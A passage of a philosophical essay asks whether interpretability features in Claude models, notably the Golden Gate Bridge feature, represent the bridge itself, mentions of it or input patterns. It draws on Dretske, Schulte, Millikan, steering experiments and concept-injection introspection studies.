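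Kirchhoff questions the mathematical side of Egan's account. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he argues that formulas like Marr's leave out the randomness in real brains, so we should give up realism about computational vehicles as well as about cognitive content. In the discussion, Egan asks him whether this would also apply to artificial systems. Sonnet's activations seem fairly safe from the objection, because computer chips carry out the model's arithmetic with only small rounding errors. Its features are more vulnerable, because the autoencoders reconstruct the activations only approximately.

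Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, gives the example of an electrical gate whose output is high if at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND. When the gate helps control a robot arm, its connections to the arm and sensors determine which description explains the arm's movements. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent in the world determines which function the gate computes. If he is right, mathematical content depends on the content that Egan calls a gloss. This is less of a problem in Sonnet's case, because engineers decided which electrical states stand for which numbers without considering bridges.

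### Does content explain anything?

In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen argues that cognitive content helps explain behaviour. Suppose the visual system computes a pattern, C, whenever someone sees a sphere, and a lighting effect can also produce C. People cup their hands to pick up whatever produces C, and if they see it on a slope they expect it to roll. They don't believe that things that merely look like spheres roll, so they must expect it to roll because they take it to be a sphere. If this way of responding is innate, it is a fact about people and not an outsider's comment. Matthen therefore thinks the line Egan draws around the "theory proper" is artificial.

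Egan could extend the theory to say that C causes people to cup their hands and expect the object to roll. In *Explaining representation*, Egan already accepts that external facts help determine cognitive content, along with the task and practical considerations. But a list of reactions would miss Matthen's point that people can distinguish real spheres from lookalikes by means other than sight, and that they apply what they have learned about real spheres to whatever produces C.

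This argument is harder to make for Sonnet, which has no equivalent of picking the object up to check. When the bridge feature is active, the model may write that people can drive across the bridge or that there is a toll. A system that took something to be a bridge, and could only write, might do the same, but so might a system that was good at continuing passages about bridges.

Orlandi argues that although we may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that the answer depends on our interests. Some contents are more plausible than others because of how the mechanism works and the system and environment it belongs to. Egan can agree with this last point, but the two disagree about whether such facts always leave more than one acceptable content. The review doesn't identify a fact that would settle the question for the toad.

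Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she argues that content isn't essential because the same kind of state could have had different content in another system. Someone who classifies states by their content would deny that an eye and an ear computing the same function are in the same kind of state. Orlandi compares this case to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and in what context. But the comparison also helps Egan, because people's purposes make the instrument an altimeter.

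Egan holds that content is explanatory only if a theory classifies states partly by their content and a natural relation determines that content. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts these conditions and argues that some research meets them. Heemskerk takes the first condition to mean that a change in content must change how the system does something or how well it does it. The example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition, in which what the system can discriminate and decode limits the contents that researchers can assign.

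The difference between "the bridge" and "mentions of the bridge" doesn't meet this condition. If forgers had invented the bridge, the first label would refer to nothing real, but Sonnet would work exactly as it does now. Heemskerk may be right about faces, but the argument doesn't apply to this choice of label.

A broader complaint is that the deflationary view is compatible with every result and so explains none of them. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* makes the related argument that if talk of representation is just convenient labelling, we lose the main reason for positing mental representations and might as well accept that some forms of cognition have no content.

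Egan agrees that content doesn't causally explain anything, but thinks its vehicles do. Successful scientific explanations often seem to leave out what they set out to explain. Biochemistry, for example, explains life without mentioning a vital force. Similarly, an explanation of why the steered model mentions fog and tolls would describe the direction that researchers changed, its effects on later layers and the training that produced those effects. "Because the feature represents the bridge" is a short substitute that is useful until someone works out these details.

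So the deflationary view makes no predictions of its own about how Sonnet will behave, though it implies that no label will predict anything that the feature's causes, effects and environment don't already predict. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model performs better when its activations match real geography or when they match word statistics. The result probably wouldn't refute the deflationary view. If matching geography worked better, Egan could include the model's reliance on that match in the theory. But a worldly label would then best explain most of the model's answers about places, and her disagreement with someone who says that the features really represent those places would have little practical importance.

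## Whether responding to both images and words rules out an input-level label

Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to a photograph of the bridge and to the bridge's name in English and Japanese, although these three inputs have no pixels or tokens in common. Someone who thinks the feature represents something in the world can infer that it represents the bridge, because all three inputs refer to or depict it.

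A defender of input-level labels can accept that no single input pattern covers all the feature's responses and still give it a label that doesn't mention the bridge. The feature could represent "these pixels, or that English name, or that Japanese name", and so on for everything that activates it. Philosophers call this disjunctive content. Such a label fits every response, but only because it was compiled from those responses. The debate about whether a list like this can be what something represents began with animals, which often recognise one thing by several signs.

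### Dretske's answer to the list

Garson traces the debate to a 1986 paper by the philosopher Fred Dretske, which begins with organisms that have only one way of detecting something. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. If a bar magnet held nearby leads them up to their death, we could say either that their internal magnets misrepresented where the oxygen is or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple organism settles which description is right.

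Suppose that one state in an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a rattlesnake and also when it hears one. It would be arbitrary to claim that the state is about the sight, because it is just as closely connected with the sound. The same reasoning applies to a feature that responds to both images and words. But Dretske saw that this reasoning doesn't rule out a list of inputs, since the state could still represent "that sight or that sound".

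His answer relies on learning. A kangaroo rat that already recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn to recognise their smell as well. The smell then triggers the same state, so the old list of triggers is incomplete. The list is finite at any moment, but the rat can always add to it, so no list stays correct over time. If the state has the same content throughout, the snake is the only candidate that isn't arbitrary.

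Dretske spoke as though the list might still be the content at a given moment, which Garson thinks was a mistake. On teleological theories, content depends on function. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the rat learns to use, and no mechanism shared by the species has the function of responding to one particular list of signs.

Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning and a meaning that stays the same over time don't secure the possibility of misrepresentation, which is what Dretske wanted from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Dretske's argument also seems to exclude representations that innate sensory systems produce. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content.

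### Constancy mechanisms

In 2018 the philosopher Peter Schulte proposed a solution that doesn't require learning. He argued that a perceptual state can represent a distant thing only if it comes from a constancy mechanism, which keeps the state steady while the input varies. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Schulte's example of a toad looking at a worm-like object one centimetre high. The object's image on the retina is 2 degrees high when the object is far away and 32 degrees high when it is close, but the same cells respond. The object is present each time they respond, although the size of its image differs.

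The cause can again be described as a list, "an image of 2 degrees, or 3 degrees, or 4 degrees". Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. A third condition covers causes that are equally natural. For example, if some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads snap at red insects because they need potassium, the toad's state could represent a red speck or a potassium-rich snack. Schulte chooses the red speck because it is the more immediate cause.

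Garson raises three objections:

- Constancy mechanisms are one way of turning many different inputs into one state, usually within a single sense. Dretske's argument covers every way of doing this, and Schulte gives no further reason for the restriction.
- The naturalness condition gives the right answer, but Schulte adds it only to get that answer. Dretske needs no extra rule, since he merely observes that some animals can learn new signs.
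- The choice between redness and potassium belongs to the "vertical" problem and not the distality problem, because both are properties of the same insect.

Schulte could answer the first objection by saying that the theory is only meant for perception. Garson replies that a more general theory is better, other things being equal.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, rejects these criticisms and argues that the Dretskean alternative faces an "empirical problem" and a "problem of changing response functions". Both topics are difficult for Dretske. An account that depends on learning applies only to systems that can learn new signs, and much of perception may not be like that. Learning may also change a system's function. If the rat's detection system gains a new function whenever the rat learns a new sign, then at each moment it has the function of responding to a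 definite set of signs, so the appeal to learning has not eliminated the list of signs.

Balthazar argues that the inputs to a constancy mechanism do have something in common. For example, if a white surface reflects all the light reaching it and a grey one beside it reflects half, they send light of intensity 6 and 3 to the eye under light of intensity 6. If the light dims to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. A visual system can keep seeing the first surface as white by treating the brightest region in view as white. The white surface is the brightest region under both lights, so the inputs share a pattern even though the amounts of light differ.

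This rule produces illusions when the lighting is uneven. If light of intensity 3 falls on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, the eye receives 3 from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey one, so the grey surface looks white. Real colour vision is far more complicated, but Balthazar argues that leading models of it also use some complex property of the incoming light as a stand-in for surface colour. If so, the system was selected for responding to this property as much as for responding to the colour.

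The naturalness condition doesn't clearly exclude the stand-in either. "The brightest region in view" is a relation between regions, not a list. The physical basis of colour is often relational too. Whether a material absorbs light of a certain energy depends on the gap between its electrons' energy and the vacant energy levels above them. Appealing instead to a surface's general disposition to reflect light may not help, because very different physical structures can produce that disposition, so it may be disjunctive itself.

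### Constancy or association?

These arguments apply differently to the two kinds of variation that the bridge feature and CLIP's neurons handle. Photographs of the bridge vary in angle, distance and light, and a network has to handle this variation to recognise the bridge in a new photograph, much as the toad handles distance. The stand-in problem also arises here, since some relation among the pixels, such as the shape of the towers relative to the cables, may appear in every photograph the network recognises.

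Physics determines how the Golden Gate Bridge looks in different light and from different angles, but people decide what to call it, and nobody could work out its Japanese name from its shape. CLIP's training rewards matching photographs with their captions whether or not the captions are correct, so the link it learns between a photograph and a name is an association, even if the network also learns something like constancy for the photographs.

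*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a useful test for the difference. To judge whether someone has identified an animal as a horse, ask what they expect to see from another angle or in other light, and what they expect it to do when offered a carrot. Researchers could similarly vary the viewpoint, the weather and the size of the bridge in a picture, then replace the bridge with a similar one while keeping everything else the same. A neuron that responded steadily through the first set of changes but stopped responding when the bridge was replaced would be tracking more than a familiar kind of scene.

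Association is enough for Dretske, who requires only that many inputs lead to one state and that the system can learn new inputs that lead to it. A network also meets the second requirement during training, because gradient descent can connect a new spelling, language or style of drawing to an existing direction if doing so improves predictions. The weights are fixed after training, so a finished model can't permanently add new inputs.

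The network may still be able to add a trigger temporarily. For example, Sonnet's addition feature responds to the name "bar" in code that defines "bar" as addition, and no list of token patterns drawn up beforehand would have listed "bar" as a name for addition. Researchers could test the bridge feature in the same way by writing "In this letter, I'll call the Golden Gate Bridge 'the Harp'" and measuring the feature's activity on "the Harp" a few paragraphs later.

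A defender of the input-level view could replace the list with a stand-in, as Balthazar does for colour. The photograph and the two names don't resemble each other, but during training they all appeared near words such as "San Francisco", "fog" and "suspension". The label could then be "patterns that appeared near such words in training". This label isn't disjunctive, doesn't mention the bridge, and suits Grindrod's holistic account of features. It would also explain why the feature is weakly active on other landmarks. But where a pattern appeared in training is a fact about the past, not something present in the input, so the label no longer describes tokens or pixels alone. It also has trouble with "the Harp", which hadn't appeared near such words before the letter introduced it.

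### CLIP's single channel

CLIP's image network receives everything, including written words, as pixels. The number of input channels matters in Dan Lloyd's theory of representation, which Aizawa (1994) examines in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*. Lloyd imagines a simple creature, Squint, that moves forward only when its two light detectors fire at once. The detectors' fields of view overlap in one region, and Lloyd holds that Squint's inner signal represents a light in that region because this is the single event most likely to have set off both.

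Aizawa shows that converging channels are neither sufficient nor necessary for representation. One domino can knock over two others that must both fall to topple a fourth. This arrangement meets Lloyd's conditions, yet the fourth domino doesn't represent the fall of the first. Conversely, a person who hears with only one ear can still describe a trumpet solo and answer a friend's greeting. If a second channel isn't necessary, CLIP's single channel is no reason to deny that its neurons represent things. Dretske's argument doesn't depend on a second channel either, since he explicitly allows a single sense to use different signs of the same thing.

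Lloyd could count the many nerve cells leading from the ear as separate channels. Aizawa replies that these cells converge on vibrations in the eardrum, so the theory would imply that people hear their eardrums and not trumpets. Counting the parts of a CLIP image as channels would lead to the same problem, since they converge on the image, whatever it shows. Sonnet's two kinds of input avoid this particular result because text and pictures converge on the things people have written about and photographed, rather than on any one input.

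### Eyes drawn in code

A later result makes the list harder to write. Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates* reported a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to eyes in ASCII art, in SVG code and in prose in several languages. ASCII art builds pictures out of keyboard characters, so an "@" may serve as an eye. SVG describes a picture as a series of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. The researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in both picture formats and removed any comments or descriptions that could have identified the parts.

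The feature's response depends on what surrounds the eye. An "@" alone doesn't activate it, but an underscore, a line of slashes for the forehead and two "@" signs together do. In SVG, a small circle activates it only after a larger circle has outlined the face. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face, the activation disappeared, although the finished picture would still contain the same shapes. Haiku processes the code from beginning to end, so when it reached the eyes, nothing had yet indicated a face.

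Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, showed similar effects with a drawing of a dog. Changing the colour or radius of the eyes made little difference to the features. In a drawing by a human artist, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes. No nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code. When they moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes, a "mouth and lips" feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar.

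These details rule out a simple list containing "@" and "circle". An input-level label would have to describe arrangements, such as "a pair of small marks inside an outline that has already appeared". Such a label resembles Balthazar's relational patterns and could cover both ASCII art and SVG, but it doesn't cover a French sentence about someone's eyes, which contains no outline or marks. The label would need a separate item for prose, while "mentions and depictions of eyes" covers all three formats.

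Anthropic researchers also found features using ordinary sentences about things such as smiles and cats, then steered Sonnet 4.5 with those features as it drew a face in SVG. Turning a "say smile" feature down produced a frown, and turning it down about half as much produced a straight mouth. The features therefore worked in a format that the researchers had not used to find them.

The work consists mostly of individual examples, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. The models' training data presumably also included a great deal of SVG and ASCII art, often next to text describing the pictures, so these formats may not have been new to the models.

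### One feature or two?

Other models don't always use one direction for a subject in both pictures and words. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trained autoencoders on the vectors that CLIP and three similar models produce for images and captions. Standard autoencoders learned mostly separate features for images and captions, even when the two matched in meaning. A method that picks out features one after another found more shared features. For example, it might first pick an image-only feature for a picture of a zebra and a text-only feature for "a zebra in the savannah", then pick the same "zebra" feature for both.

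*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which each concept has one direction for images and one for text, and the two may differ. An autoencoder trained on both images and text then has to assign the two directions to the same feature. *SAVERA* (2026) trains its features to correspond across images and text by using a shared encoder and rewarding agreement between an image and its caption. The training objective therefore partly explains any features in such a system that respond to both images and words.

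The Sonnet autoencoder had no such objective. But since its training data was all text, it would probably have missed any feature that Sonnet uses only for pictures of the bridge.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, studied how Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, combines pictures and words. They trained a separate network for each layer to imitate part of that layer's computation using sparse features. Features that combined visual and semantic concepts appeared only in the higher layers. Features for things that look alike clustered together and were active together, which suggests that the model represents pictures in a distinctly visual way even in the part that processes language.

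An input-level label could therefore be right for many features in the lower layers and wrong for some in the higher ones. When a picture feature and a word feature both feed into a later feature, they are much like the rat's sight and hearing. Listing them describes how input reaches the later feature, but doesn't settle what that feature represents.

### What a new format can show

An invented example shows how much the responses to different formats count for. Suppose researchers have seen the bridge feature respond to the bridge in five formats: sentences in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and photographs. They fit two labels to these results. One is a fixed list of the five kinds of pattern, and the other names their common subject. Each label predicts a response in each format with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are on the two labels,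 is

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.9}\right)^5 = 1$$

so the five results don't favour either label, however impressive their variety.

Now the researchers try a format that neither label was fitted to, such as an SVG drawing of the bridge with no words in it. The label that names the subject predicts a response with probability 0.8. The list contains nothing like this drawing, so it allows only a 0.1 chance that the feature responds for some other reason. If the feature does respond, the ratio is

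$$\frac{0.8}{0.1} = 8$$

Someone who thought the two labels equally likely beforehand should now give the list a probability of 1 in 9. If the feature doesn't respond, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, which favours the list by 4.5 to 1.

After seeing the result, a defender of the list can add SVG drawings as a sixth item to make the list fit again. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, describe how to treat hypotheses about meaning as models with adjustable parameters. In those terms, each new format adds a parameter to the list. Because the defender can always extend the list to fit known results, a fair test requires them to write it down before the experiment.

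By this standard, some of the existing evidence counts against a fixed list. Templeton and colleagues found and labelled the bridge feature using text, then tried it on photographs. Anthropic's steering of SVG faces also went beyond the format in which the researchers had found the features. But the model may already have been trained on formats that the researchers hadn't yet tested, so a defender of the list can say that training had completed it and researchers are only discovering its items. A name invented in the prompt, like "the Harp", is a better test of this reply.

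None of these tests can show whether the feature represents the bridge or mentions and depictions of it. The label "mentions and depictions of the bridge" predicts a response to the SVG drawing with probability 0.8, the same as the worldly label, so a response doesn't favor either one. If all three labels start with a probability of one third, a response lowers the list to about 6% and raises the other two to about 47% each. Testing more formats would lower the list's probability further but leave the other two equal, because any input about the bridge is itself a mention or depiction of it.

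More precise statistics also wouldn't decide between an input-level label and one for a thing in the world. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober consider eight theories, and 240 combinations of them, that determine a state's content only from its possible causes and the probabilities connecting them. Some can assign a single cause as the content rather than a disjunction of causes, and some can assign a distant cause rather than a nearer one, but none can do both. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián similarly argue that theories based on the strongest statistical connection tend to pick out causes too close to the state.

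Sonnet shows why. With its weights fixed, let $A$ be the bridge feature's activity, $I$ the full input and $B$ the fact that the bridge exists. Then

$$\Pr(A \mid I, B) = \Pr(A \mid I)$$

Once we know the input, knowing about the bridge doesn't improve our prediction of the feature's activity.

The same equation holds for a snake and the signals from an animal's senses, yet Dretske and Schulte still have a reason to choose the snake as what is represented. The sight, sound and smell of a snake have no obvious common link nearer to the animal than the snake. But every route from the bridge to Sonnet passes through something people have made about the bridge, such as a passage of text. That link is always present and isn't a long list of alternatives, so it meets Schulte's first two conditions about as well as the bridge does. It also meets the third condition better, because it is more immediate.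 Garson's objection to that condition isn't a reason to choose the bridge here. Redness and potassium belong to one insect, but a passage and a bridge are different objects, so choosing between them is a distality problem.

Schulte's conditions are meant for perception, and a defender of the worldly label could prefer Karen Neander's rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under this rule, a response represents the more distant cause if selection favoured responding to the nearer cause as a means of responding to the distant one. Evolution favoured toads that responded to certain patterns of light because this was a way of responding to prey. Pre-training may likewise have favoured responding to certain tokens as a way of responding to passages about the bridge. To conclude that the feature represents the bridge itself, the defender would also have to show that responding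 to those passages was a means of responding to the bridge, even though pre-training compares the model's predictions only with text.

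## Whether changing the model's output shows what a feature is about

The inputs that activate the bridge feature can't show whether it represents the bridge itself or only mentions and pictures of it, but its effects on the model's output might. When Templeton and colleagues turned the feature up in conversations unrelated to bridges, Sonnet produced text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a natural inference is that the feature is about the bridge. They call their steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses its features.

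The trouble is that the effect is also text. From the feature onwards, the chain runs:

clamped feature → later layers → output tokens → reader → the bridge

Sonnet's output is connected to the bridge only through a reader who knows what the words mean. The distality problem arises again here, because we could say that the feature makes Sonnet produce certain tokens, that it makes Sonnet mention the bridge, or that it brings the bridge itself into Sonnet's processing.

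### The same rise under every label

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$ and its logit rises by $\Delta$ while the others stay the same, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

Suppose that in a conversation about lunch, "bridge" has a probability of 0.001 of being the next token, and clamping the feature raises that token's logit by 5. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the probability rises to 0.148/(0.999 + 0.148), or about 0.13.

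We would expect the steered model to write "bridge" under all three labels. If the feature represents the bridge, later layers produce text about the bridge, whose name contains the word. If it represents mentions of the bridge, later layers continue the text as though someone had just mentioned it. If it represents certain token patterns, later layers favour the tokens that followed those patterns in training, which often included "bridge". The same is true of "fog" and "toll", so collecting more bridge-related words from the steered model doesn't help us choose between the labels.

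If pressing a button on a jukebox plays a song about the Titanic, we learn that the button selects that record, but not whether to label the button with the ship, songs about the ship or the slot that holds the disc. Similarly, clamping a feature can show that it affects the network's output, but we need a separate argument for how to label it.

Williams and colleagues describe a related criticism that Harding made in 2023 of a method that erases information from a model by repeatedly finding and removing a direction that carries it. Harding argues that the method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other content that confounds the result. "The bridge" and "mentions of the bridge" are an extreme case, since Sonnet has never encountered one without the other.

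### What later layers use the feature for

Some theories give effects a much larger role. On Ruth Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has adapted them to work together. A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger.

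The philosopher David Papineau gives a similar example in *Teleosemantics*. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. On this view, each call represents the situation in which the response to it would help the monkey survive, so the responses connect the calls with leopards, eagles and snakes.

A defender of the worldly label could treat the first half of Sonnet as the producer and the second half as the consumer. The second half uses the bridge feature to write about the bridge, so the feature would represent the bridge. But on Millikan's theory, what the feature represents depends on what it had to correspond to on the past occasions when using it helped. In pre-training, using it helped when the passage was about the bridge and words such as "toll" came next. Beavers lose something when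 they dive and there is no danger, but the second half of Sonnet would have predicted text just as well if the bridge had fallen down, as long as people had kept writing about it in the same way.

Another difficulty comes from how Millikan's defenders answer a different objection. The objection is that a frog snapping at a fly needs oxygen as well as food, so its perceptual state should represent oxygen too. The defenders answer that a state's content includes only conditions specific to that state, and oxygen is there whether or not the state is active. The Golden Gate Bridge is likewise in San Francisco whether or not anyone is writing about it. The feature's activity varies with whether the current passage is about the bridge.

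The feature could still represent the bridge itself if it works like a name, referring only to the bridge while other activity supplies the rest of "this passage is about the bridge". But then the argument depends on how the feature combines with other states, which making the model talk about the bridge doesn't show.

Clamping is also the wrong kind of use for Millikan's theory, which concerns the "Normal" way a consumer works, meaning the way it worked on the occasions that explain why it exists. Sonnet's later layers never received a bridge feature at ten times its maximum during training, so their response to one is only indirect evidence of what training shaped them to do. Millikan also rejects the common reading of her theory on which the consumer alone determines content, and in recent work she argues that normally produced representations carry information about what they represent.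 So even a theory that stresses use does not let us determine what a feature represents from steering results alone.

The division into producer and consumer may not suit Sonnet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mention doubts about whether it suits complex systems such as vertebrate brains. In a language model, every layer between the first and the last uses the output of earlier layers and produces output that later layers use. The halfway point, where Templeton and colleagues looked for features, is therefore not an obvious border between a producer and a consumer.

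### Labels drawn from outputs and weights

If a feature's effects are a guide to what it is about, researchers could use those effects to label it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits, and lists the tokens that score highest. The other clamps the feature while the model runs on random pieces of text, and lists the tokens whose logits change most. In both cases, a language model then writes a label from the list.

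To test the labels, they gave a second language model three sets of text, one from steering with the feature and two from steering with other features, and asked which set fitted the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Google's Gemma 2, the second model chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels drawn from the usual activating excerpts, and 56.5% with labels drawn from the first list. The labels drawn from activating excerpts generally did better when the test was to predict which inputs activate the feature.

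They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, in another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it makes the word "war" more likely in the output, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who had only clamped this feature would probably have labelled it "war", although little of the text that activates it is about armies. For the bridge feature, the two labels happen to agree.

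Clamping can even support a token-level label. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered Gemma 2 models as they continued short openings such as "She saw a". One feature, from an early layer, responds to the word "primary". Setting it to a high value made the model write "school" over and over, while a low value had no visible effect. This fits the label "the previous word is 'primary'" better than "primary education", because "school" usually follows that word, whereas a feature about primary education might have led the model to write about pupils and classrooms.

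The steered Sonnet's output about fog and tolls is more varied, but someone could also describe it as what usually follows a mention of the bridge. A feature from a later Gemma layer behaved differently from the "primary" one. It promotes the word "hair", and when it was set to a well-chosen value, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues call features like the "primary" one input features and features like the "hair" one output features, and found that few features score highly as both.

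Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out a feature's role from the weights, without running any text through the model. They compare the direction the encoder reads with the model's vector for each input token, which shows what tends to switch the feature on. They then compare the direction the decoder writes with the weights that produce logits, which shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. They call a feature "semantic" if the tokens most closely tied to it have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its effect is concentrated on a few of them.

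On the output side, about 24% of features passed in the smaller of two Gemma 2 models, and about 26% in the larger. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. More features passed in the first and last layers than in the middle, and this pattern is more informative than the overall shares. Arad and colleagues likewise found that features in the middle layers mostly score low as both input and output features. The bridge feature comes from the middle of Sonnet, so if Sonnet resembles Gemma, a list of tokens is less likely to be a good label for it than for a feature near either end.

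Liu and Deng then checked their predictions by removing features on text where they were active. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing another feature of the same strength changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. So a change of 5 in a single logit is realistic.

Features can also affect how attention heads move information between tokens. An active feature can change which earlier tokens its own token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to that token. As Liu and Deng point out, a feature could have a precise role of this kind without matching any recognisable token on either side. To find such a role, researchers have to look at what the model computes, as well as which words it makes more likely.

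### Changing an answer instead of a topic

Two of Templeton and colleagues' experiments come closer to this. In the first, they gave Sonnet a short program with a function that multiplies two numbers, and asked what the function returns for 1 and 2. Sonnet normally answered 2. When they clamped the addition feature at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

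If the feature only made words such as "add" and "plus" more likely, there would be no particular reason to expect a 3. The 3 depends on the numbers in the prompt, and with 4 and 5 the answer would change from 20 to 9. Later layers seem to use the feature to select which operation to carry out. One example can't establish this, because a feature that simply favoured the token "3" would also have changed the answer, though it wouldn't account for the explanation. Running the test on many pairs of numbers would be an easy way to settle the question.

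The second experiment used the code-error feature. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a correct program for adding 1 and 2 and clamped the feature at 3 times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message to the effect that Python can't add two whole numbers. When they gave it a program with the misspelling "rihgt" and clamped the feature at −5 times its maximum, it ignored the error and gave the answer 3.

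An effect on a single word could explain these results. Python's error messages begin with "Traceback", so a feature that only raised or lowered the logit of that word would produce an error message in the first case. In the second, it would leave the next most likely continuation, which could well be 3. This explanation fits less well with a variation in which the researchers added the marker that begins a new line of code. Sonnet then rewrote the function with "right" spelled correctly, and lowering the logit of "Traceback" would not correct a variable name. However, Templeton and colleagues warn that this behaviour depends on details of the prompt.

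If steering a feature changes what the model infers, that is evidence against a label that only lists words. In these two cases, at least, it doesn't help to decide whether the feature represents a thing or mentions of it, because the program that multiplies and the misspelled variable are themselves text in the prompt. "This function adds" is a claim about that text, not about an object outside it, such as a bridge.

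Researchers could run a comparable test for the bridge by writing a story in which someone walks north across an unnamed bridge, activating the feature only on the words "the bridge", and asking which county the walker reaches. If Sonnet answered "Marin", and activating a feature for another bridge produced the right county for that bridge, the features would be doing more than making the bridges' names more likely in the output. But Sonnet learned from text that the Golden Gate Bridge leads to Marin, so both the worldly and the mention-level label would predict that answer.

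### An injected concept and the text on the page

Researchers can also separate the labels by testing whether the model treats an artificially activated state as part of its input. If a direction for bread meant "the word 'bread' occurs here", adding it while the model reads a sentence should make the model behave as though the sentence contained that word. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Claude models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

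Lindsey computed his directions from differences in the model's activations, not with an autoencoder. For the bread direction, he recorded the activations just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then gave the model an unrelated sentence, such as one about an old clock on a wall, and added the bread direction to the activations on that sentence's tokens only. In one version of the prompt, he asked the model what word it thought about while reading the sentence, and in the other he asked it to repeat the sentence.

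He used 50 pairs of sentences and words. To grade the first answer, another model picked the most closely related word from a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, the model had to copy the sentence exactly. A model passed on a pair only if it got both right. At their best settings, all the models did well above chance, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best. So at moderate strengths, the model could name bread without inserting it into the sentence.

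This is a problem for the simplest token-level label. But Lindsey suggests that the two tasks may use different layers of the model, with copying relying on earlier layers and answering the question about thoughts relying on later ones. The later layers might still hold something about the text, such as its topic. Under a mention-level label, the injected direction would mean roughly "this passage has to do with bread", and a model in that state could still copy the sentence correctly.

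Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests a fourth label. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Opus 4.1's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he added the bread direction to the activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. As a control, he added the direction for a different word. Adding the bread direction only after the answer had no similar effect. Later processing seems to use the state as a record of what the model was going to say. On a theory like Millikan's, that would be a reason to label the state "about to say 'bread'", which refers to neither a loaf nor the input. This reading is more plausible because Lindsey recorded the direction when the model was about to talk about bread.

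Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and the standard Claude models never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. If models could identify the concept by inspecting their own states, their answers might be evidence about what those states represent.

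*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 14%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses had no apparent connection to the injected concept.

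Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual but don't reliably detect what it is. When a model does name the right concept, they think the cause is ordinary steering, which makes a model talk about a concept whether or not it has detected it. Correct answers became much rarer when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, which supports this explanation. In Lindsey's sentence experiment the injection had also stopped by then, so the bread direction must have influenced the answer through the model's record of the sentence. But the model needn't have recognised its own state, because information about bread could reach the answer and make "bread" more likely, as in the logit example.

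### Values the feature never takes

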